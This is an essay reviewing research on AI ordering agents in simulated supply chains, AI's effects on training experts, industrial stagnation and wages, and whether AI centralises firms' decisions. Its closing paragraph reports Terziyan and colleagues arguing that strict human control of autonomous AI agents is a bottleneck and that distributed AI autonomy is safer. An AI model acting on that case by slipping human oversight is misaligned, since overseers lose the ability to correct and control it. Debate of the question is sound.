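Sterman's players played the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. They pay for unsold stock, and usually twice as much for each order they cannot fill. Researchers now have language models play the game too, so the models can be roughly compared with people.

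*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with teams drawn from more than 100 students. The best agents ran on a small model from the Qwen family, with a spending limit and information about customer demand. Over 20 weeks, these agents' costs averaged 652, compared with 3,207 for the students, a saving of 80%.

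A few student games with very high costs account for much of that gap. The median student team spent 1,735. The best agents' average cost was still 62% lower than that, and slightly lower than the best student team's 695.5. But GPT-5 mini without any help cost 2,142, which is 33% less than the average team and 23% more than the median one. An older model, GPT-4o mini, cost 7,093. The results therefore depend heavily on the model and on whether the comparison is with the mean or the median team.

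Long and colleagues were more concerned about consistency. They ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand each time, and GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in one run. With the Qwen model, upstream orders differed from run to run even when customers bought four cases every week. They call this amplification of the agents' own randomness the "agent bullwhip".

It works much like the ordinary bullwhip effect, because a supplier cannot tell whether a customer's orders changed at random or because demand changed. The paper proves a lower bound for the resulting variance in a simplified chain. Suppose each firm's stock target fluctuates randomly with a variance of 1, and each stage multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by 1.48. At the fourth firm, the variance of orders is then at least 2 × (1 + 1.48 + 1.48² + 1.48³), or about 16, even though demand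 from end customers never changes.

The students' costs also varied widely. Their standard deviation was 93% of the mean, even after the researchers excluded one team that had costs of 208,920. For the three models in the longer game, it was between 26% and 52%. However, the students' figure measures variation between teams, whereas each AI figure measures variation between runs of the same model. A company can learn which planners to trust, but that helps less if the same planner may behave quite differently next month.

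A spending limit cut the Qwen agents' average cost by 22% and their variation from 26% to 12% of the mean, while taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 tries did not make the agents steadier. Training the model on results from the whole chain worked better than the limit, cutting average costs from 1,585 to 952. But training a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone made the chain do worse than no training. Real suppliers are separate companies that seldom show one another their costs, so a spending limit is probably the more realistic remedy.

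Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found a bullwhip effect in supply chains run by DeepSeek and GPT models, even though the agents knew how customer demand varied. The median variance of the agents' orders was 12 to 23, depending on the model, compared with a variance of about 7 for customer demand. In two earlier experiments with people, the medians were 20 and 31, so orders in the typical AI chain varied somewhat less than in the typical human chain, or about as much. The mean variance differed far more, at 29 to 58 for AI and over 1,000 for people, because the agents placed extreme orders much less often.

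Showing agents the other firms' stock and unfilled orders reduced the variance for all four groups of models, but Long and colleagues found that similar information often made results worse. The difference may be due to demand, which jumped from four cases to eight without warning in their game but varied around a known average in the other. A firm therefore can't assume that more data will steady its agents.

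### Why the newest results disagree

Two papers from November 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether AI ordering agents amplify swings in demand. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, had three small models run a four-company supply chain, and the variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the most distant supplier. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose orders in normal weather varied less than customer demand at every stage.

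The models' ability is one likely reason, and the way the ratio is calculated is another. Demand in Amar's game stayed close to 12 units a period, and two of the models tended to order nothing for a while and then a large batch. A firm that alternates between 0 and 24 units has an order variance of 144. If demand never strays more than 3 units from 12, its variance is at most 9, so the ratio of order variance to demand variance is at least 16 even if every customer gets served. The chains met at least 94% of customer demand in every game. Such batches are a nuisance for a factory that has to make the goods, but a ratio of 100 was less harmful than it sounds.

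Amar also ran some games twice with the same settings and the same customer demand. In one case the supplier's ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. The experiment was partly meant to measure the effect of a fire at the supplier's plant, but that effect looked large in one set of runs and negligible in the other. Three games per condition are far too few to tell how a model responds to a disruption, and companies that try out an ordering agent for a month could easily misjudge it for the same reason.

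Some of the wild orders were zeros that the software recorded when a model failed to return a usable answer. In the first round this happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. A real purchasing system could have the same flaw, which would look to its suppliers like a sudden loss of demand. Repeating the last order or asking a person would be a safer default.

### A storm warning that made things worse

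Joo and colleagues studied how agents respond to news of a disruption that may never happen. In their simulation, an overseas factory ships goods through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11 all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17. On day 15 the forecast changes to 70% or 30%. If the port closes, it stays shut for three days and then needs about 12 more to clear the waiting cargo.

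The researchers compared the agents with an order-up-to rule of the kind described above. The warning can slightly improve that rule's performance if the importer alone stocks up and orders just half of the expected shortage.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Cost added by a closure without warning | Average change in cost from having warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | 55 | −8 |
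| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 47 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 37 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 15 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 14 | +169 |

The warnings raised the average cost of every AI chain, by roughly 3% for Terra, 4% for Sol, 7% for Opus and 16% for Sonnet. Only the increases for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant, since the experiment used just ten patterns of demand. Three of the four models ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a chain that covers the expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. The added cost came from holding extra stock in every chain except Sonnet's.

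The Sonnet chain suffered most because its wholesaler ordered extra goods from the importer both before and during the closure. Those orders drained the stock of the importer, the one company that needed a reserve, and it could not restock while the port was shut. When the port closed as forecast, the warning roughly tripled the importer's backlog. Each company's precaution seemed sensible, but together they created a shortage, which is one way a swing in orders can lead to the failed deliveries in the network model.

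In the table, the AI chains that cost the most in normal weather lost the least when the port closed without warning, because they held more stock. The cheapest rule was also the most exposed to the closure. This is the same trade-off between efficiency and safety that moves a network towards its threshold. All the AI chains cost less than a rule that imitates Sterman's players, which cost 1,284 in normal weather. But that rule is a formula from a 1989 experiment with different demand, and nobody has yet tested people on the same typhoon warnings.

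All four companies in a chain used the same model, run at a low reasoning setting. A chain with different models might react less uniformly. Unlike these agents, real companies could also buy through another port.

### What evidence from real supply chains would have to show

All these experiments put AI agents in simulated supply chains with four companies and one product. They show how agents may go wrong and are useful for testing a spending limit before a company relies on it. They cannot establish whether firms that use AI lose more or less output when a real port closes or a supplier's factory burns down.

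There is little real-world evidence on that question, because American firms that use AI still use it least often in production, distribution and sourcing. Some car plants seem to have kept working through the Amazon outage of October 2025, but probably because of their on-site computers rather than AI. The JLR shutdown does not help answer the question either, since it would have happened whether or not suppliers used AI in purchasing.

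A useful study would take one disruption, such as a port closure, and test whether firms that had handed their purchasing to AI were more or less fragile than similar firms that had not. It would have to match firms on size, number of suppliers and stock levels. Large firms adopt AI more often and can also afford more suppliers and bigger stocks, so an unmatched comparison would make AI purchasing look safer than it is.

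Testing whether AI makes an industry more resilient would require data from the whole supply network, not just from the firms that adopt it, because adopters may only be getting scarce supplies before their rivals. Suppose an AI buyer learns of a chip shortage a day before its rivals and orders three months' supply. Its own factory keeps running, so it looks more resilient, while a competitor without chips has to stop. Total output may be no higher than it would have been without the AI, and could be lower if the chips sit in a warehouse.

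## How industry could stagnate

A supply network could withstand port closures and cyberattacks and still stop improving. Cars would arrive on time, but they would be no better than last year's and no cheaper to make. AI might contribute to this if firms train too few people to replace their experts, stop trying methods on which their software has no data, or pay so much less in wages that they lose the customers whose spending pays for new plants and products. Each of these could happen without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

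### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

Most experts learned their trade by doing easy work. A young metallurgist at a steelworks spends several years testing samples and writing up routine faults, and in doing so learns which faults matter. If AI takes over the routine work, the steelworks has less reason to hire beginners, and at first hiring fewer of them just saves money.

Consider an industry with 1,000 experts. Each year 5% of them leave, and 50 people who have just finished eight years of training take their places. Then firms halve their intake of trainees. The number of experts stays the same for eight years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. After that only 25 people qualify each year, and the number of experts *t* years after the cut is:

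500 + 500 × 0.95ᵗ⁻⁸

This gives about 800 experts after 18 years, and the number eventually settles at 500. If managers notice the shortage in year 18 and restore the full intake that year, the number still falls to about 700 by year 26, when the first of the extra trainees qualify, and then takes more than 20 years to get back to 900.

Having fewer experts doesn't have to slow improvement. If AI made each of them 25% more productive, 800 could do the work of 1,000. AI may also help beginners advance faster. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and estimated that junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't, though abler scientists may be more likely to use AI. But research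 teams that used AI also had 31% fewer junior members. Faster training would let an industry correct a shortage of experts sooner, but the eventual number of experts would still depend on how many people enter the field.

Individual firms have a weak incentive to keep that number up, since a trainee who qualifies at one steelworks can take a job at another. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with this problem. Workers learn from the tasks that firms leave to them, and the skilled ones become managers, who use AI to create new kinds of work. Cheaper AI therefore removes some beginners' tasks and helps create others.

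If people learn enough on the job, the model can have two long-run outcomes. In the better one, skilled managers keep creating work that beginners learn from, and cheaper AI speeds this up. In the worse one, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", cheaper AI removes beginners' tasks until hardly anybody learns. Firms earn about the same profits in both, so they have little reason to avoid the trap. The best policy in the model taxes the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidises spending on new ones. A general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging the creation of new tasks as well as automation. The model does not show which outcome any real industry is heading for.

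### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

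Two further findings fit the worry about training. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks in place of workers. Employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

Google economists attributed the gap to interest rates rather than AI, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and persists when they exclude technology firms. Other weaknesses in their evidence are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the diverging trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the ADP records do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what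 AI caused.

Other studies have had mixed results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish study mostly covered people who already had jobs, while the American gap comes largely from people whom firms never hired. The Danish data also ended in 2024, and the American gap has grown since.

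In industry, the American result is more relevant to office jobs than to the shop floor, because a language model can do much of a junior buyer's or production planner's work but little of a trainee welder's. If the pattern is real and applies to manufacturers, the first people they run short of may be those who can plan, purchase and design.

### Learning with AI

Beginners who do get hired may learn less if AI does the difficult part of each task. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints (prepared with teachers) instead of answers, and a third with only their books and notes.

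The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised with books and no chatbot, while pupils who had received hints did about the same as those with books. Higher practice scores with AI therefore did not mean that pupils had learned more, and a plant manager who judges trainees by their work with AI could overestimate what they know.

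The trial covered only a few sessions of school mathematics, but there is some evidence from adults too. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, who found that workers randomly assigned to use AI learned fewer of the skills they needed to progress.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found the opposite. An AI assistant helped inexperienced staff most, and staff who had used it stayed faster during outages. The assistant suggested wording modelled on the best employees' conversations, so beginners saw good examples all day. The difference may be whether the learner still has to do the work. A maintenance trainee who has to diagnose a pump before seeing the AI's diagnosis would probably learn more than one who only reads it.

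### Systems that know only the existing process

Even an industry with plenty of experts could stagnate if it stopped experimenting. Suppose a car factory's paint oven has always run between 140 and 150°C. A model trained on the oven's records can find the cheapest settings in that range, but the records contain nothing about a different paint that hardens at 80°C and might save far more energy. The factory would have to test that paint, and would probably spoil some car bodies in the process.

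AI can also make such a trial look less attractive. If the existing process costs $100 per car and a new one would cost $105 at first but $70 after a few years of development, the new process initially costs $5 more. If AI then cuts the cost of the existing process to $90, the initial difference grows to $15, though the new process would eventually cost $20 less. A manager judged on this year's costs will find the trial harder to approve.

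Some AI systems do experiment. McElheran and colleagues describe how a reinforcement-learning system on a production line could try new settings and improve quickly, but would lose output whenever a trial went badly. Engineers can limit these losses by restricting how far the system may move from known settings, but this also limits what it can discover.

Hao and colleagues conducted the largest study of whether AI narrows research. They used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how wide an area random batches of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less area than batches of papers that did not. Later papers citing the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less than those citing the same non-AI paper. AI papers clustered in fields with plenty of data. Scientists had a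 strong personal incentive to use AI, because those who did published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations.

The 4.63% figure compares the breadth of papers that used AI with that of papers that did not, though people often describe it as a contraction of science. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so their narrower focus can hardly have shrunk science as a whole. Some clustering is also unsurprising when papers share a family of methods. The finding would matter more if most research came to use AI and still concentrated on topics where data are available.

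*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found the opposite effect for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on those that already had one. AlphaFold made these neglected proteins easier to study by supplying data where there were none. But Hill and Stein have found no sign so far that this shift has reached early-stage drug development in industry.

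AI can also find methods that no one has recorded. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose computer programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in 48 steps, whereas the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also devised a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. A computer can score thousands of such programs in a day, but testing a new car paint may take months of exposure to sun and salt. AI is therefore likely to speed up experiments most where testing is fast and cheap. Where a process is slow and expensive to test, experiments could still not happen unless a firm decides to pay for them.

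### Knowledge that nobody replenishes

An engineer who works out why one batch of steel cracked learns about that furnace and about steel in general. The general knowledge spreads to other plants through papers, standards and people who change jobs. If AI explains the cracked batch, the plant gets its answer, but there may be nothing to pass on. Brazilian engineering professor A. Scotti raises this problem in the paper by Cunha and colleagues, asking who will supply AI with knowledge in the long term.

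*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI advice could erode general knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and each is more valuable when combined with the other. People produce both kinds of knowledge through their effort to learn. When AI gives them advice about the particular case, they make less effort, and the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks. Learning then becomes less rewarding, so people reduce their effort further.

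A much simpler version shows why the strength of this feedback matters. The stock of general knowledge starts at 1 and moves towards the level that current effort can maintain, settling where stock equals effort. AI reduces effort by 30%. If nothing else changes, the stock settles at 0.7. If effort also falls with the square root of the stock, the stock settles where stock = 0.7 × √stock, which is 0.49. If effort instead falls in direct proportion to the stock, the stock falls to zero, because each loss of knowledge reduces effort by the same proportion.

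In the full model, general knowledge can vanish if AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. More accurate AI can then leave people worse off in the long run, although it improves every decision at first. If AI produces some general knowledge itself, general knowledge still falls but stops before it reaches zero. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help.

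In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept the mechanism but criticise how people have presented it. Collapse depends on how much effort people withdraw, and the model includes no estimate of this. Professional norms or a regulator's rules may keep people investigating even when AI has an answer. Kallel and El Louadi also dispute the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and AlphaEvolve's new multiplication method is a clear counterexample.

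The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be working out the same problems in private, so the knowledge could still exist where nobody can measure it. That would not help industry much, because firms cannot learn from their competitors' private chats.

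In the model, one policy that could help is to make AI's advice deliberately less accurate, but this would be hard to justify in a chemical plant. Requiring engineers to publish or share the causes of serious faults is more practical, and it uses the only remedy that always works in the model.

### What Toyota and Tesla learned

Toyota ran into the limits of automation before modern AI. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the company had set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese factories where staff made parts by hand. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran in charge, argued that people have to master a job before they can improve the machine that does it. Workers who had hammered crankshafts into shape by hand found ways to cut waste on the automated line by about 10%. Toyota still used robots, but it used manual work to train people and to find improvements that machines repeating the same movements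 would not have produced.

Tesla had a more immediate problem with the highly automated line it planned for its Model 3. The company aimed to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but did not reach that rate until June 2018. Elon Musk, its chief executive, admitted in April 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and added an assembly line in a large tent, where more of the work was manual.

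Tesla corrected its mistake within months because everyone could see how many cars left the factory each week. If Toyota had never set up its workspaces, no weekly figure would have shown the missing 10%. Over-automation is therefore more likely to last when it only stops improvement than when it stops production.

McElheran and colleagues found signs of the less visible kind of stagnation in American factories. Older plants that adopted more AI tended to drop established management practices, especially reviewing performance figures with front-line workers and making sure staff knew the production targets. Such practices let managers learn what workers have noticed. In one car plant the paper discusses, workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used these notes to improve the whole line. A plant that replaces this system with AI may lose information that sensors don't collect.

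### Lower wages and fewer customers

The third worry is that automation could reduce sales. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the savings, but the workers then buy less from every firm. If all firms do this, their sales may fall more than they expected, leaving them with less money and less reason to invest in better products.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, made this argument precise. In their model, *N* identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves *s* but costs the whole industry ℓ in lost sales, of which the firm itself bears only ℓ/*N*. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate *k*. The outcomes, as long as they lie between 0 and 1, are:

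share each firm chooses = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*

share that is best for all firms together = (*s* − ℓ) / *k*

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so *s* is $70. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. With ten firms and *k* equal to $100, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, though all would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. Their average gain over not automating is $1.16 per task, compared with $6.13 if they all stopped at 35%. No firm can profit by stopping early on its own, because it would give up the savings from further automation and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

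In this example, firms still gain a little from automation, but they would lose overall if AI were only slightly cheaper than people. If AI cost $70 per task, automating a task would save $30 but destroy $35 in sales. Each firm would still automate, because it would bear only $3.50 of that loss.

The result depends heavily on how much displaced workers spend on the industry's own products. Half their income is plausible for the economy as a whole but far too high for cars. If workers spend 5% of their income on cars, the gap between the level of automation each carmaker chooses and the level that is best for all of them falls from 31.5 percentage points to about 3, because a carmaker that replaces its staff mostly reduces demand for other industries' products. The argument therefore applies mainly to automation across the economy rather than in one industry alone.

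Economists have several standard replies, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test most of them:

- Displaced workers have usually found other jobs, because new technology also creates new work. This reduces the loss, and nearly removes it if the new jobs come quickly and pay as well as the old ones.
- Wages may fall until people are worth hiring again. In the model this makes firms automate less, but they still automate too much, and lower wages also reduce spending.
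- Owners may spend what workers no longer can. In the example, they would have to spend half of the savings on the industry's products to cancel the effect.
- AI can make products cheaper, so that a smaller income buys as much as before. The paper concedes that its results, which count money rather than goods, leave out this benefit.

Governments and central banks can also support spending. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, modelled an economy in which automation moves income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners, who save more. If policy doesn't react, this shift can cause a slump, and firms invest less because they expect weak sales. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom.

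Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties for the central bank. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay, so the bank must accept some inflation to bring real wages down. Later, demand may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high, though they do not predict a slump. They therefore recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which lowers firms' costs and supports workers' incomes.

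There is little sign of such a slump so far. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which biases the figures upward, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that displacement on the scale they describe has not happened. They suggest watching for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, because a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. Even if a slump came, the immediate problem would be lost jobs and output. Productivity still rises in the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe, so industry would stagnate only if weak investment lasted long enough to outweigh the gains from automation.

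### Productivity after adoption

McElheran and colleagues found that productivity at plants that adopted AI early followed a J-curve, falling and then recovering. This is evidence against AI already causing stagnation, which would keep productivity low. Their main comparison showed a small average loss, but it was clear only for total factor productivity. The difference in output per worker was too small to distinguish from zero.

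A second method gave a much larger loss. It focused on plants whose use of AI depended on whether they happened to have staff with AI skills. At these plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cut total factor productivity by about 44% and cost the average plant about $11 million, roughly its whole annual profit. These plants made up only about 3% of the sample, and most had digitised relatively little beforehand, so the estimate shows how badly adoption can go at an unprepared plant rather than what to expect at a typical one.

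Measured the same way, plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people, which is consistent with losses from a costly reorganisation. Older plants also dropped management practices, which could account for about half of their loss. If so, part of the dip came from giving up a way of learning from workers, which a plant will not necessarily recover just by waiting.

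A third comparison followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017 and found losses of about 2%. From 2017 to 2021, firms that were already using AI in production and survived the period grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. This is the best available evidence against stagnation in manufacturing, but it covers only four years, and in the training example the number of experts stays the same for the first eight.

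### Telling a dip from stagnation

A temporary dip lowers the level of productivity, while stagnation lowers its rate of growth, and the two can be easy to confuse in the first few years. Suppose three plants start with the same productivity. The first does not adopt AI and improves by 2% a year. The second loses 5% when it adopts AI, then improves by 3% a year and catches up with the first after just over five years. The third gains 10% at once by automating beginners' work, but then improves by only 1% a year, and the first overtakes it after nearly ten years. A survey taken three years after adoption would rank the second plant last and the third plant first, even though the third has the slowest growth.

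Researchers therefore need to track growth for well over a decade and count the plants that close. Firms that waited that long would discover a shortage of experts too late to train replacements. They can look for earlier signs by counting how many trainees they take on for each expert who leaves and testing, after two years, what those trainees can do without AI. They can also record how many of their trials each year use a material or method missing from their data, and how many of those trials reach production. If these numbers stay steady while productivity dips, the plant is probably just adjusting. If they fall while productivity rises, the plant may be using up skills and ideas that it has stopped replacing.

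## How industrial decisions could concentrate in a few firms and AI suppliers

Once a plant stops replacing its own experts, decisions about how it runs could move from the shop floor to head office. A carmaker's central software might set the oven temperatures and stock levels that plant managers used to set. Decisions could also move from many firms to a few, for example if the three motor makers with the best planning systems drove out thirty others. They could also move from industrial firms to the companies that supply models, chips and cloud computing. A door supplier might stay independent, but its purchasing would depend on a model that another company trains, prices and can withdraw.

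Concentration among industrial firms and concentration among AI suppliers don't always go together. A small motor maker that rents good planning software may be able to compete with larger rivals, which keeps decisions spread over many firms, but it also becomes dependent on the software's supplier.

### The knowledge a planner lacks

The classic argument against concentrating economic decisions is that central planners lack local knowledge. Hayek (1945) made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, in response to economists who thought a central board could plan production. He accepted that a board of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but people also rely on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle, whose skills are going to waste, or what surplus stock is available when deliveries fail. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a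 board, because statisticians have to group things that differ in quality or location. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on such knowledge.

That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices supply most of this information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why.

Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change. If next year were like this year, a board could write one plan and keep to it. His argument against central planning therefore applies most strongly during a disruption. It applies to monopolies as well as governments, since he described monopoly as halfway between central planning and competition.

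### How AI could bring local knowledge to head office

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that sufficiently powerful AI would remove two obstacles to central control. AI could make local knowledge available to head office by reading old records, learning experts' habits from traces of their work and finding patterns that no person had noticed. It could also process far more of that knowledge than any human planner.

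Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running plants. Each manager decides how much effort to put into improving a plant, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. Owning the plant strengthens a manager's position when they divide the profits, so ownership affects how hard the manager works. Two quantities matter:

- λ is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort.
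- α is the share of that value, before the multiplication, that a manager could earn without headquarters.

Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns both plants and to 1/6 + α/2 if each manager owns one. Headquarters itself always has more reason to invest when it owns everything. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more if:

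λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to multiply the value of a manager's effort by more than 1.6. But this assumes headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it cannot, a second plant is useless to headquarters without the second manager, so the gain from coordination disappears and the managers should own the plants, as Hayek would have said.

With *N* plants, of which headquarters can handle only *K*, the condition becomes:

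λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten plants, λ = 2 and α = 0.2, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better only if *K*, the number of plants headquarters can handle, is at least seven. AI that raises *K* from four to eight would meet that condition even if nothing else changed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are writing about AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, so this is mostly a claim about the future. They say decisions could stay local because AI trained on past data can fail in rare situations, some decisions have to happen faster than a signal can reach the centre and return, and laws may require a person to decide. They also expect local judgement to be especially valuable in turbulent periods.

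Factory sensors record much more than the statistics available when Hayek wrote in 1945, but only what somebody chose to measure. An operator may know that a valve sticks on cold mornings even though no instrument shows it. Hayek allowed that others could use such knowledge with the person's "active coöperation", so operators could report it to a central system. The system would then depend on operators still paying attention to the valve, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may give people less reason to invest in their skills.

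Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, points out that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local managers. In a restaurant chain, much of the expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters, while local managers follow a manual. AI that gave a local owner the same expertise could make headquarters unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central control to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. The customer-support assistant that learned from the best employees' conversations fits Goldfarb's view better, since it passed their knowledge to beginners, and a firm can gather knowledge centrally without making its decisions centrally.

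### What computers have done to local managers

The clearest examples of centralisation come from shops and predate modern AI. In the 1980s the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock and how much of it.

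Factories are harder to run this way than cookie shops, which have few products and similar branches. Research on earlier computers is also mixed. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) cites studies which found that American and British firms had become flatter or more decentralised, and that firms with more information technology tended to delegate more. Computers can help a plant manager make decisions by showing the whole order book, or help head office make them instead by showing what every machine is doing.

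It is still unknown whether AI shifts authority inside industrial firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name this as a question for researchers to test. The closest evidence is indirect. McElheran and colleagues distinguish factories that make goods to order, which rely on workers to handle exceptions, from factories that make goods for stock, which rely on forecasts. AI that forecasts demand seems better suited to those that produce for stock. The older plants that stopped reviewing performance with front-line workers may also have reduced those workers' influence, but this doesn't show that head office gained any.

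A direct test of whether AI shifts decisions from plant managers to head office would be fairly easy. Researchers already ask plant managers how much they may spend without head office's approval, and could ask the same managers again a few years after their firms adopt AI.

### Centralised firms in the 2008 crisis

Those questions about spending come from the surveys that Aghion and colleagues used to compare firms in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, interviewers asked managers of medium-sized manufacturers in ten wealthy countries how much they could invest on their own authority, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers then tracked sales at 1,330 of these firms and at about 8,800 American plants from a separate Census survey.

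In industries whose exports fell, sales at the more decentralised firms shrank by 8.2% a year, compared with 11.8% at the more centralised ones. At those rates, the decentralised firms would lose a little over a fifth of their sales in three years, and the centralised ones almost a third. The gap among the American plants was nearly the same, at 3.5 percentage points a year. In industries whose exports did not fall, the international sample showed no significant difference between the two kinds of firm.

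A crisis could favour either centralised or decentralised firms. Head office may be more willing to close a failing product line, but local managers may see sooner what customers still want. Aghion and colleagues found that delegation helped most where firms were adding and dropping many products, which suggests that local knowledge made the difference. Firms were not decentralised at random, so some other quality could have protected them. However, the result also held in comparisons between plants of the same firm, and centralised and decentralised firms had grown at similar rates before the crisis.

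The advantage disappeared after about five years, and Aghion and colleagues don't claim that decentralisation is always best. But their result shows that a firm can centralise in good years without visible harm to its sales and still suffer for it later. Decentralising again in the middle of a crisis is slow. As its losses grew in the depression of 1920–21, the chemical company DuPont argued for months over whether to appoint a "dictator" or give its divisions more power, and eventually chose the divisions.

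AI might show head office what local managers used to see, which would remove the disadvantage that centralised firms had in 2008. But a model trained on data from normal years is likely to be least reliable when customers suddenly change what they buy, which is also when delegation helped most. Until someone repeats the study with firms that use AI, it is safer to assume that plant managers should keep the authority to depart from a central plan.

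### Who is the planner when AI decides?

Terziyan and colleagues use Hayek to defend autonomous AI, comparing human supervisors to central planners. They argue that close human control would create bottlenecks because agents often have richer and faster data than supervisors can follow. They also draw on other economists to argue that competition produces more innovation than planning, and that several overlapping authorities are more resilient than a single hierarchy. They conclude that distributed autonomy, within legal and ethical limits, would be safer than strict human control.

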